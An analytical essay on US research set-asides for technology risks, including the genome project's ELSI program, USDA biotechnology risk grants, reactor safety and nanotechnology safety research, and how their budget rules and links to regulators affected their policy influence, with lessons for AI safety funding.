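# Why Some Research Set-Asides for Technology Risks Had Influence and Others Did Not, and What This Means for AI

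## What a risk set-aside is, and the programs compared

A risk set-aside is the part of a technology program's budget that a rule reserves for studying the technology's dangers or ethics. The best-known example is in the Human Genome Project, the 1990–2003 effort to map and read human DNA, whose US sponsors spent a few percent of their money on research by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. US agencies have also paid for research on the hazards of gene splicing, nuclear reactors, engineered crops, nanomaterials and devices that act on the brain, though not always under such a rule. Some of this research changed how people built or regulated the technology, and some seems to have had very little effect. The difference now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has put ethics components into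 Bridge2AI, its program for preparing biomedical data for AI, and there are proposals to reserve money similarly for AI safety research.

### The rule, and what it is not

A set-aside is part of a larger sum that a legislature or an agency reserves in advance for one purpose, so that the people who run the larger program cannot spend it on something else. It is often a percentage, in which case the amount depends on the budget base, the total from which the percentage is taken. It can also be a fixed sum. In *Public Law 103-43* (1993), which also set the genome project's ethics share, Congress told the NIH director to reserve $5 million a year for three years to build and renovate primate research centers.

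Unlike a set-aside, an ordinary budget line is money the legislature grants for a purpose in its own right. Genome research had its own lines at both NIH and the Department of Energy by the start of the 1988 fiscal year, as Cook-Deegan recounts in *The Human Genome Project*. If risk research has a separate line, Congress can cut it and leave the technology's budget alone. Under a percentage rule, funding for risk research rises and falls with spending on the technology.

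A fee on industry raises money from companies instead of drawing on a public research budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, collects most of its budget from the firms it licenses. The amount raised depends on who has to pay and how much, so the fee can keep funding research after the government stops promoting the technology.

People easily confuse ethics conditions on grants with set-asides because both attach to research money. NIH's safety guidelines for gene splicing, for example, bind every institution that takes NIH funding, but they set aside no money for studying risk. A requirement described in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) is closer to a set-aside. Applicants to certain genomics programs must include a component on the ethical and social issues that their own research raises. This produces funded ethics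 research, but no rule sets its total size, and each component belongs to the project it studies.

### Watson's press conference and the 1993 act

The genome project's set-aside began at a press conference on October 1, 1988, when a reporter's question prompted James Watson to announce that 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget would support studies of its ethical, legal and social implications, soon shortened to ELSI. Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had just taken charge of the genome effort at NIH. Juengst, who ran the ELSI branch at NIH from 1990 to 1994, gives the fullest account in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) and calls the decision unilateral. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Watson recalled the figure as three percent and said that he had promised it "without thinking", and that it was probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

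Two planning studies, one by the National Research Council and one by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had already warned of discrimination based on genetic tests. But according to Juengst, nobody had suggested that the project should pay for work to address such ethical questions.

Congress did not force the idea on NIH, although people often think it did. Juengst writes that the appropriations subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised as everyone else. In 1990 one of its members, David Obey, pressed Watson hard to explain what the program was for. Watson's colleagues at NIH were just as hard to persuade. When he told the institute directors that the cat was already out of the bag, a senior official asked him why he wanted to "put the cat on TV".

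Juengst offers a generous and a crass explanation of why Watson set the money aside. The generous one is that many of the molecular biologists behind the project had lived through the gene-splicing controversy of the 1970s and remembered it as a success for scientific self-policing, so they saw public discussion as a normal part of their work. The crass one is that they wanted to avoid opposition, and fewer people would have reason to oppose genetic research if the project helped protect people from the misuse of genetic information. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) adds that both participants and outside observers saw the money as a political tax that Watson was willing to pay. These motives may all have played a part, but an offhand remark at a press conference is weak evidence for any of them.

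NIH kept the promise. It issued its first call for ELSI proposals in March 1989, and under the formal plan for the project's first five years, the share would rise from 3 to 5 percent over three years. The Department of Energy, the project's other US sponsor, had no plan to set money aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Gore said that doing so would signal whether the department deserved to be taken seriously. The department then committed 3 percent of its genome budget.

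Until June 1993, the share rested on the agencies' own commitments, and a later director could presumably have dropped it. That month, Congress made it a legal requirement at NIH through the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act (Public Law 103-43). The director of NIH's genome center now had to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the center's appropriation for proposals on the ethical and legal issues of the genome project, including patents. For ethical issues, this minimum would lapse for a year if the director certified to two congressional committees that too few proposals met the applicable requirements.

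Sources differ on what the 5 percent is a share of. Juengst describes the original plan as a share of the center's grant-making money. The 1993 wording, on a plain reading, applies the percentage to everything Congress appropriates for the center's purposes, including planning, training and public communication. Dolan and colleagues report that the National Human Genome Research Institute, as the center has been called since 1997, measures its 5 percent against its budget for research by outside scientists. FindLaw's copy of the code still includes the minimum, in nearly the same words.

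### The other five programs

Watson's generation remembered the controversy over recombinant DNA, a technique first reported in 1972 for moving genes from one species into the cells of another. Researchers feared that they might make viruses more virulent or bacteria more resistant to antibiotics, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In 1974 a group of prominent scientists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments, and in 1976 NIH issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. Its formal plan for this work dates from 1979 and was updated in 1981, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. NIH funded the work according to that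 plan, and no rule reserved a percentage of funding for it.

Reactor safety research is older. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created after the Second World War, both promoted and licensed nuclear power, and it paid for research on reactor accidents. Congress abolished the commission in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) because it found that separating licensing from the commission's other work was in the public interest. Development went to a new energy research agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which received its own research office for studies it considered necessary to its licensing work. In 1977 Congress also required the regulator to prepare a long-term plan for projects to develop new or improved safety systems, a requirement that is now part of the U.S. Code (2016). The 1974 act sets no percentage for research, but it says the regulator's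 funding should reflect the need for effective regulation "in relation to the growth of such industry".

The Agriculture Department's biotechnology risk grants date from a farm act of November 1990, when companies and universities were beginning to take genetically engineered plants and microbes out of the laboratory. The grants pay for research on the effects of releasing these organisms, such as how far they spread and whether their genes pass to wild relatives. *Title 7—Agriculture* of the U.S. Code, in wording that Congress adopted in 2002, requires the secretary of agriculture to set aside at least 2 percent of the department's spending on biotechnology research for these grants. The secretary also defines what counts as biotechnology research, and so has some control over the total from which the 2 percent is calculated.

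Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where familiar materials can take on new physical, chemical and biological properties. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and by 2015 Congress had given it about $20.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The properties that make nanomaterials useful might also make them toxic, so the initiative includes environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. The initiative has no central fund from which to reserve a share for EHS research. Each agency draws up its own nanotechnology budget, and the initiative's budget is the sum of these.

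The BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2013, pays for new tools to record and alter brain activity. Its first federal funders were NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. These tools raise questions about consent, the privacy of brain data and the care of volunteers who still have an implant when a trial ends. NIH set up a group of neuroethics advisers and later began awarding grants for research on these questions, though no law sets a percentage of the budget for them.

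Only the genome project's ELSI program and the Agriculture Department's grants are therefore set-asides in the strict sense. Recombinant DNA, reactor safety, nanotechnology and neuroethics are comparison cases, in which public money went to risk or ethics research under some other arrangement. They are included because two programs are too few to compare, and because judging the value of a set-aside requires comparing it with the alternatives. Strict set-asides in other countries are left out because they answered to different legislatures and regulators, which would make it even harder to tell what caused what. Dolan and colleagues list several, including one in the Netherlands, which earmarked 4 percent of a genomics budget in 2001 for ethical, legal and social studies.

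### Four design choices

The US programs differ in four ways that might plausibly affect whether anybody acts on the research.

The ELSI program's budget is a percentage of other spending, regardless of how much its research questions cost to answer. A needs-based budget instead starts with a list of questions and estimates the cost of answering them. The part of the 1993 act on AIDS provides a clear example. Congress told the director of NIH's Office of AIDS Research to draw up a plan and estimate its full cost "without regard to the probability that such amounts will be appropriated". The estimate went straight to the president, and the head of NIH could comment on it but not change it.

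Who controls a set-aside is a separate question from how large it is. NIH's genome institute exists to advance genomics, which makes it the promoting agency, and it also chooses which ELSI proposals to fund. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no duty to advance nuclear power and chooses its own safety research. This makes it an independent funder, meaning a body that pays for risk research and is neither run by nor answerable to the promoting agency. The commission is independent only in that sense. It still depends on Congress, and the 1974 act allows it to buy research services from other agencies, including the promoting agency.

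The programs also differ in the kind of research they fund. Upstream research studies the technology itself and its hazards, early enough to change how people design it or whether they go ahead. NIH's experiments on the risks of recombinant DNA were upstream because scientists were still deciding which experiments to allow and what containment to require. Downstream research takes the technology's development as given and studies its effects, or policy for its use. For example, an ELSI grant to study how insurers might treat people with a known genetic risk funds downstream research. The line between the two can blur, since a study of how far an engineered crop's pollen travels is upstream while the crop is in field trials, but much less so once farmers grow it.

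Finally, some programs have a regulatory link, a formal duty that ties the research to a regulator. Before choosing research areas for its biotechnology grants, the Agriculture Department must consult the head of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, the branch of the department that regulates engineered plants. It must also coordinate the research with the Environmental Protection Agency's research office. The genome institute has no comparable duty. Its ELSI advisers wrote in 2003, in a paper that Dolan and colleagues quote, that it had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies".

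| Program | Dates | Funder | Budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA risk assessment | 1970s; formal plan from 1979 | NIH | Research plan; no fixed share |
| Reactor safety research | Atomic Energy Commission until 1975; separate regulator since then | Atomic Energy Commission, then Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No fixed share; since 1974, funding for the regulator in line with regulatory need |
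| Human Genome Project ELSI program | Announced 1988; grants from 1990; legal floor from 1993 | NIH; also the Department of Energy, which later ended its program | NIH: 3 percent rising to 5, then at least 5 percent by law; Energy: 3 percent |
| Biotechnology risk grants | Created 1990; current wording from 2002 | Department of Agriculture | At least 2 percent of the department's biotechnology research spending |
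| Nanotechnology EHS research | Initiative launched 2000; funding from fiscal 2001 | Participating agencies, each from its own budget | No central fund and no fixed share |
| BRAIN Initiative neuroethics | Initiative announced 2013; neuroethics grants later | NIH | No fixed share in law |

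## What counts as influence

To compare these programs, we need to find out which arrangements led people to act differently. Risk or ethics research can influence four things. Engineers may change a technology's design, for example by recoating a nanoparticle because tests showed that it damages lungs. Regulators may change their rules, and legislators or judges may change the law. Researchers may change how they run their studies and what they teach their students.

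Influence on a research field is the easiest kind to miss. By late 1989 geneticists had found the gene behind cystic fibrosis, which made it possible to test healthy people for a faulty copy. The ELSI program paid for a group of clinical studies on how to offer such tests and how people coped with the results, and the American Society of Human Genetics urged caution about testing until the studies were finished. Several other NIH institutes then started similar studies, according to Juengst. The program also trains people, and spent about $4 million on this in 2020, or 18 percent of its budget, according to Dolan and colleagues.

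Many of the relevant decisions happen outside government. Burke (2014), in *Translating “ELSI” into Policy*, points out that hospital and university review boards, professional societies, health insurers and venture capital investors all make policy on genetics. Their decisions probably leave less of a public record than laws do, so counting only laws and regulations will miss some influence.

If experiments show that a hazard is smaller than people feared and a regulator drops a precaution as a result, that research has influenced the rules as much as if the regulator had added one. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines partly because of such findings. Counting only new restrictions would make reassuring results look worthless and would favor programs that raise alarms.

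### A three-step test

Research had influence if the people making a decision used it, their decision changed, and a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign or research that somebody else paid for would not have changed the decision anyway.

The use of research can be traced through citations, testimony and meetings. Showing that a decision changed requires knowing the previous rule or what the decision-makers had intended. Showing that the research caused the change is much harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The evidence for this is strongest when decision-makers were on record as taking the opposite view, and weakest when many groups were already pressing for the same result.

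A lesser-known episode in the ELSI program's history does well on all three steps. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits employers from discriminating against disabled people. In April 1991 the ELSI Working Group, a panel that advised the NIH and Energy Department programs, asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the act protected healthy people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The commission, which enforces the act's employment rules, at first said no, because a genetic risk is not an existing disability. After three years of negotiation involving ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, the commission reversed its position in 1995.

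The commission's initial refusal is good evidence that it would not have acted on its own, at least not then. Juengst says the working group's question started the process. As head of the ELSI branch, he had a stake in the program's reputation, but the dates and the reversal are documented. The practical gain was modest, however. The commission's guidance did not have the force of a statute, and in 1999 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of disability in three other cases. It is also unclear how much credit the set-aside deserves, because the two agencies funded the working group from their administrative budgets, on top of what they had reserved for ELSI grants.

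### Four outcomes and their other causes

Supporters of the program usually point to bigger decisions. Dolan and colleagues list many of them, including two federal laws, a Supreme Court ruling and several NIH policies. They describe how ELSI work contributed to some of these decisions but do not examine whether the decisions would have been made without it. At least one of the three authors works at a center that the ELSI program funds.

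The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 prohibits group health plans from using genetic information to decide who is eligible, and from treating it as a preexisting condition unless a doctor has diagnosed an actual illness. Dolan and colleagues trace these provisions to an insurance task force set up by the ELSI Working Group. The task force sent its recommendations to the White House, and the working group's chair, Nancy Wexler, briefed Hillary Clinton on them at an awards dinner. The Clinton administration included the recommendations in its 1993 health reform bill. That bill failed, but the narrower law passed in 1996.

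The law looks very little like what the task force wanted, which is a problem for this account. The task force's members recommended health coverage for everyone, at a price that did not depend on a person's health. They also thought it increasingly arbitrary to treat genetic tests differently from other medical tests. The 1996 law gave genetic information special treatment and left the rest of the system largely unchanged. Insurers could still turn away people seeking their own coverage, or charge a whole group more because of one member's genes.

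The working group's July 1995 workshop is a more likely source. It recommended barring insurers from using genetic information to set eligibility rules, which is close to what Congress did a year later. But the working group ran the workshop jointly with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a public-private partnership that had its own reasons to care about genetic testing. The law was mainly meant to let workers keep their insurance when they changed jobs, so Congress would probably have passed most of it anyway. ELSI work may well have supplied the wording on genetic information, but the evidence for this is mostly the recommendation's timing and its similarity to the law.

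The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information. The path to it began with the 1995 workshop and a second one, on employment, in October 1996. The organizers published the second workshop's recommendations in *Science* in March 1997. That July, President Clinton asked the Labor Department for a report on the subject, and in February 2000 he based an order on it that stopped federal agencies from using genetic information in employment decisions. Extending the restriction to private employers required an act of Congress.

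In a Virginia Tech thesis, *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation*, DeWeese tried to measure how far the workshops had shaped the bills. DeWeese checked six bills from the 1999–2000 Congress for five features that the workshops had recommended, such as a ban on adjusting premiums and a penalty for violations. Five of the bills had at least four of the features. DeWeese also surveyed people who had worked on the recommendations, evaluated the ELSI program or sponsored the bills, and 19 of the 39 who could be reached replied. Of the 11 respondents who had worked on the bills or the recommendations, seven said that the bills included the recommendations.

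DeWeese concludes that the program had a "substantial impact" on the legislation, but warns that a match does not prove influence. The match is rather weak evidence because DeWeese adapted four of the five features from an earlier study of insurance laws that predated 1996, so a bill copied from those laws would have scored almost as well. The survey has a similar problem, since seven of the eleven participants came from the ELSI workshops and were partly assessing their own work. The most useful reply came from Representative Louise Slaughter, who sponsored two of the six bills and later the 2008 act. She said that she had exchanged information with the ELSI side in person and that the legislation included the recommendations in full.

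That is decent evidence of use, but many other people wanted the law. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 adults, 85 percent said employers should not be able to obtain a person's genetic information. By May 2001, more than 100 organizations had endorsed Slaughter's new bill and about 225 of the 435 House members had co-sponsored it. Congress still took another seven years to pass a law, so a lack of ELSI research did not cause the delay. The program probably affected the act's contents more than whether Congress passed it.

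In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Myriad Genetics could not patent two human genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer merely because it had isolated them. According to Dolan and colleagues, ELSI research informed a report by a federal advisory committee on genetics, which became part of the evidence in the case. This influence was indirect, and there were other strong causes. The American Civil Liberties Union brought the lawsuit on behalf of scientists, doctors and patients, and the Justice Department also argued that isolated genes should not be patentable. The Court relied on an old rule that nobody can patent a product of nature. Research on how patents affect patients may have helped to motivate the challenge, but the legal question did not depend on it.

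The early program was also weak on patents. In *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, Hanna (1995) complained that the working group had left commercial interests and intellectual property off its list of priorities. When NIH's plans to patent gene fragments caused a dispute in the early 1990s, Congress gave the issue to its own Office of Technology Assessment.

**Consent and data sharing at NIH.** Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with improving consent forms for genomic studies and with shaping NIH's policies for sharing data from genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find variants linked to disease. The research had a short path to policy because NIH both paid for it and wrote the policies. The program had also placed ELSI studies inside several large genomics projects, close to the scientists who had to recruit volunteers and handle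 their data. By 1996, Juengst already thought that work on the conduct of genome research was the program's greatest practical success, although it had not been on the original agenda.

NIH would have needed some policy even without ELSI research. Federal rules already required informed consent, and geneticists wanted to pool their data for scientific reasons. In 2008, NIH also had to remove pooled datasets from open access after geneticists showed that they could tell whether a particular person's DNA was in one. ELSI research therefore probably changed the content of these policies rather than causing NIH to adopt them. Even so, this is the most plausible of the four claims, since NIH could act on the research without having to persuade Congress or a court.

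### The sceptics and a reply

The program's critics mostly doubt that policymakers used the research at all. Hanna, a science policy consultant, argued that the grants led mainly to academic books and articles that few policymakers would read, and that no formal channel carried the findings to them. *Informing technology policy decisions* (McCain, 2002) treated the ELSI programs as a critical case of research meant to inform decisions about technology. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002), in the same journal issue, cited McCain and Hanna to support its view that ELSI work had not been "well-integrated" into either science policy or research and development. *Lessons learned from the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications program (ELSI)* (Fisher, 2005) drew on the criticism for criteria to select and assess research on the social effects of nanotechnology.

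These critics were writing before the 2008 act and the Myriad ruling, so they cannot settle what the program contributed to either. In 2009 the genome institute gave Johns Hopkins University a small grant to study how often ELSI scholars and their work appeared in congressional hearings, bills and agency reports. The program was almost twenty years old by then, but according to the project's abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, its effect on policy had never been systematically assessed. Even a complete count of such appearances would mainly show use, which is only the first step of the test.

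The phrase "political tax", which Hanna took from a 1993 conversation with Juengst, is a criticism of Watson's motive for funding the research, not of what the research achieved. Lori Andrews, a law professor, resigned as chair of the working group in 1996 in protest at interference by the genome center. She later reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But Hanna reports that people who had worked closely with Watson thought he sincerely believed the research was needed. Whatever he intended, the employment commission's reversal shows that the program had some effect.

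Some ELSI researchers reply that direct policy impact is the wrong standard. Burke and seven co-authors, including Juengst, made this case in *The translational potential of research on the ethical, legal, and social implications* (2015). In Burke's summary, policymakers weigh many trade-offs and do not always follow the evidence, so a good study can easily change nothing. Researchers should therefore be answerable for the quality of their work and their efforts to communicate it. Dolan and colleagues agree that requiring ELSI programs to demonstrate a direct effect on policy would be a mistake.

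This is a fair defense of individual researchers, who cannot control what Congress does, but it is less convincing for a whole program. NHGRI, the genome institute, had supported more than 190 research and education projects by 2000, and the Energy Department more than 95. Bad luck can explain why any one project changed nothing, but it is a weaker explanation if nearly all of them changed nothing. Burke accepts that the public investment needs some measure of success and suggests citations in policy documents, researchers' participation in policy discussions, and new concepts or draft policies. These are all easier to count than influence, but a program could score well on them without changing any decisions.

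### The limits of comparing six programs

Even if we knew exactly how much influence each program had, it would be hard to say which design choices produced it. With only two options for each of the four choices, there would be sixteen possible designs, and we have six programs to compare.

The choices also tend to occur together. The ELSI program combines a percentage budget, control by the promoting agency, mostly downstream research and no link to regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research program differs in all four respects, so if reactor research had more influence, any of these differences could be the reason.

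The difference in influence could also come from the technology. Engineers can measure how hot reactor fuel gets when the cooling fails, and a regulator can use the measurements to set a temperature limit. The harms that ELSI researchers study are much harder to measure. In a 1996 survey that DeWeese describes, 22 percent of 332 members of genetic support groups believed that they or an affected relative had been refused health insurance because of a genetic disorder. That is a reason for concern, but a regulator can't learn from it how often insurers actually did this, or what rule would stop them. Research on measurable hazards may look more influential no matter who funds it or how.

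Comparing the same technology under different arrangements, such as reactor research before and after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, helps because it keeps the type of hazard roughly constant. But it doesn't keep the politics constant. The pressures that led Congress to create a separate regulator may also have made officials more willing to act on safety research.

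## Fixed percentages and budgets set by need

Of the four design choices, the way a program sets its budget is the easiest to compare, because it leaves figures behind. A percentage rule is one line of arithmetic:

budget = share × base

If Congress reserves 5 percent of a $400 million program for ethics research, the ethics researchers get $20 million. They don't have to argue every year about what their work is worth, and if the program grows by half, so does their money.

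A fixed percentage has three weaknesses. First, Congress usually sets the percentage, but someone still has to decide which spending it applies to. Under a 5 percent rule, excluding $100 million of spending costs risk researchers $5 million. Second, someone has to decide which projects count as risk research. An agency can meet the requirement by funding more of this research or by applying the label to projects it wanted to fund anyway. Third, the percentage is normally a minimum, and an agency that would rather spend its money on the technology has little reason to exceed it.

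### ELSI money since 1990

The ELSI program received $1.57 million in fiscal 1990, $18.9 million in 2016 and about $22 million in 2020, according to Dolan and colleagues. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* lists $23.53 million for fiscal 2023. Funding therefore grew fifteenfold between 1990 and 2023, not adjusted for inflation.

Most of the increase came from growth in the total budget. If the 1990 money was 3 percent of the total, the total was about $52 million. If the 2023 money was at least 5 percent, the total was at most $471 million. So the total grew about ninefold, while the share rose by two-thirds. The ethics money could therefore grow fifteenfold without anyone having to conclude that the need for research on the ethics of genomics had grown as much.

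Between 2018 and 2021, NHGRI's budget for research by outside scientists rose from $391 million to $437 million, and the ELSI part of it rose from $21 million to $23 million. Dolan and colleagues give the ELSI share for the four years as 5.37, 5.19, 5.12 and 5.26 percent. These shares are not accurate to two decimal places because they are calculated from ELSI amounts rounded to the nearest million. An error of half a million dollars would change the share by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the 2020 share may have been almost exactly 5 percent. Even in 2018, when the share was highest, the program got only about $1.5 million more than the 5 percent minimum.

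One would expect these shares if the required minimum had become a maximum in practice. But NIH had already reached 5 percent in 1991, two years before Congress made it compulsory, so the law locked in a number that the agency had chosen for itself. NHGRI may also have received too few good proposals to justify spending more, which would have produced the same shares.

NHGRI also keeps the minimum lower by basing it only on outside research, which excludes the institute's own laboratories and staff. The 1993 act is loose about what counts toward the minimum. It covers "reviewing and funding proposals", so the cost of reviewing applications seems to qualify. Of the 2023 money, $13.8 million went to studies that researchers proposed themselves and $2.6 million to training. Another $5 million went to activities that NHGRI initiated, including research centers, a resource website and a conference.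 Ethics studies within larger genomics projects received $0.7 million. These are all reasonable ways to support a field, but some of them are arguably not research.

The Energy Department's 3 percent was less secure than NIH's share because the 1993 act covered only NIH, leaving the department bound only by its own promise. By the end of fiscal 1999, the department had spent $18.2 million on ELSI work and NHGRI more than $58 million. Around that time, outside advisers urged the department to employ more than one person on the program. The department was still helping NHGRI set up ELSI research centers in 2004, but Dolan and colleagues report that it eventually ended its ELSI grants.

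The statute probably helped NIH's program survive, since a director who wanted to drop the ELSI grants would have had to ask Congress. But the Department of Energy might well have lost interest in this research even with a law in place. The genome project ended in 2003, and an energy agency had less reason than a medical one to keep studying what genetic tests do to patients.

The president's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed folding NHGRI into another NIH institute, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, according to NHGRI. This might have undermined the statutory 5 percent floor, because the merged institute might have had no separate genome budget to apply it to. The floor's drafters may not have anticipated such a merger. NHGRI was still operating under its own name in August 2026.

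The ELSI program continues, but with less support around it. *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) says that NHGRI had lost its communications office staff and could not update its website. The working group, which advises on the ELSI program, thought it imperative for NHGRI to tell researchers that it valued their work and still had money for it. *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) shows that in May 2026 NHGRI proposed to renew its main calls for ELSI proposals with only minor changes. In June, NHGRI (2026) posted a forecast of the next call. By August, NHGRI was cutting back on calls devoted to particular topics, according to NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026), though NHGRI still listed the impact of genomics on society as a focus.

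A percentage rule protects a program's money but not the staff who run it or tell applicants about it. Without those staff, researchers might think the money has gone and stop applying. The director could then have grounds to use the 1993 act's exception for years with too few acceptable proposals. If the director used it, the floor would lapse without any change in the law.

### Two percent of a number that the secretary defines

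The base for the Agriculture Department's biotechnology risk grants is much less certain, because the U.S. Code reserves "at least 2 percent" of spending on biotechnology research "as defined and determined by the Secretary". The original 1990 act set the rate at 1 percent. Congress doubled it when it rewrote the section in 2002 but left the budget provision otherwise much the same.

Doubling the share doubles the budget only if the base stays put. The section does not oblige the secretary to publish either the definition or the total, so an outsider who wants to know the base has to work backward from the grants. In 2026 about $5 million is available, according to the *Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research Grants Program* (2026) notice from the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which helps to run the program. If the department is complying with the law, then:

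base ≤ $5 million ÷ 0.02 = $250 million

The result is an upper limit, because the law requires the department to withhold at least 2 percent. If it withheld 4 percent, the base would be only $125 million. The limit would be a little higher if some of the withheld money paid for running the program instead of for grants.

Whether $250 million is a fair total depends on how the department defines biotechnology research. A narrow definition might include only projects that create genetically engineered organisms, while a broad one might include any breeding project that uses modern DNA tools, which could be much of what crop and livestock scientists do. If the broad definition gave a base of $1 billion, the law would require at least $20 million a year for risk research, four times what the program now offers. A secretary could therefore quadruple the program, or shrink it, by changing the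 definition, without a change in the law. Anyone checking the department's total would need a list of the projects it counted.

The law is stricter about how the department uses the money. It names the types of research that get priority, and NIFA requires every research application to address one of five program areas that follow this list. This makes it hard to pass off ordinary crop breeding as risk assessment. Applicants must also design studies that will be useful to federal regulators.

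But nobody seems to have estimated the cost of answering the regulators' questions. NIFA expects to make seven awards in 2026, of up to $650,000 each, for research projects lasting two to four years. The projects could study plants, insects, fish, livestock, microbes or gene drives, which are engineered genes designed to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow. Seven grants can cover only a small part of that range. The set-aside percentage and the funding it applies to determine the number of grants, regardless of the state of the science.

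### Nanotechnology without a fixed share

Nanotechnology is a useful comparison because the government spent heavily on studying its risks without a percentage rule. Each agency decided how much to spend on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. The shares below are calculated from Congressional Research Service spending figures, except for the 2006 EHS amount, which comes from a federal audit.

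| Fiscal year | EHS research ($ million) | Total nanotechnology research ($ million) | EHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 1,351.2 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554.4 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 1,701.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 88.0 | 1,847.3 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 1,574.3 | 6.5% |
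| 2015 (estimate) | 98.9 | 1,487.8 | 6.6% |

On these figures, nanotechnology safety research did better without a fixed percentage than ELSI research did with one. Its share rose above 5 percent in 2012 and stayed there. In 2013, total spending fell by 17 percent while safety spending rose by 5 percent, to $115 million. If a law had fixed the share at its 2012 level, safety spending would have been about $92 million.

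The jump in safety research's share of spending in 2013 is limited evidence, for two reasons. First, the Pentagon accounted for $256 million of the $307 million drop in total spending, and it had never paid for much of the safety research. In 2006, five civilian agencies supplied 96 percent of the safety funding. Second, officials reorganized their spending categories in 2014, and the figures from 2013 onward use the new ones, so the change in categories may explain part of the jump.

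The opposite happened when the 2009 economic stimulus act gave nanotechnology research an extra $511 million, which the table leaves out. Only $12 million of this, or a little over 2 percent, went to safety research, about half the share in that year's regular budget. A percentage rule would have given safety research more. ELSI, which had such a rule, did receive extra money from the stimulus act.

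Congress also considered a floor for nanotechnology. In 2008, Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, circulated a draft National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act that would have reserved at least 10 percent of federal nanotechnology research money, or roughly $150 million a year, for EHS work. The House passed a bill of that name the same year by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate did not act on it. The House tried again in 2009 with much the same result. In 2010, Congress removed similar provisions from a larger science bill before passing it. Further bills in 2014 and 2015 had not got past committee by the end of 2015.

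It is unclear why the agencies increased safety spending anyway. Congress and outside groups pressed them to do so for much of this period, and the prospect of a 10 percent floor may have encouraged them to spend more voluntarily. If so, the proposals had some of the effect of a rule even though they failed. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but spending had started to rise before Gordon's draft.

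### Three counts of the same research

All of this assumes that the money labeled as safety research was spent on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked this in *Nanotechnology* (2008). Its auditors looked at all 119 projects that the five main agencies had listed as EHS research in fiscal 2006. They read abstracts and grant applications, judged each project independently, and asked the agencies about doubtful cases.

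Twenty-two of the projects, which cost about $7 million of the reported $37.7 million, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of them explored how nanotechnology could benefit the environment or health by cleaning up pollution or detecting dangerous chemicals and microbes. The National Science Foundation and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had funded all 22.

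Agency officials said they had used the EHS category because nothing else on the form fit better, and nobody had told them how to divide a project between two categories. GAO did not accuse anyone of cheating. The White House budget office looked only at totals, not at individual projects. GAO also found undercounting at NIH, which was funding drug delivery research that would provide useful safety information by showing how nanomaterials behave inside cells. NIH did not count this work because safety was not its main purpose.

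The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, applied a stricter test to the same year. Its staff sorted the projects that the government had listed as relevant to risk into four grades of relevance and estimated each one's budget from public sources. In *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*, the group reported 62 highly relevant projects, costing about $13 million in all. That was about 1 percent of federal nanotechnology spending. The group had earlier put the 2005 figure at $11 million, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.

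Andrew Maynard, the group's chief science adviser, told the House science committee in written testimony on *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* that the initiative claimed about five times the $13 million, or around $65 million, for "risk related research" in 2006. Estimates of the government's spending on nanotechnology risks that year were therefore $13 million, $31 million, $38 million or around $65 million, depending on who counted and how.

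The lowest number is not necessarily the most accurate. Deciding that a study is "highly relevant" takes more judgment than deciding what its main purpose is. Basic work on how particles enter cells, for example, may turn out to matter more than a test of one product. Maynard was also asking Congress for more risk research in the same week that the group published its count. But the group published its list of projects, so anyone who disagreed could regrade them.

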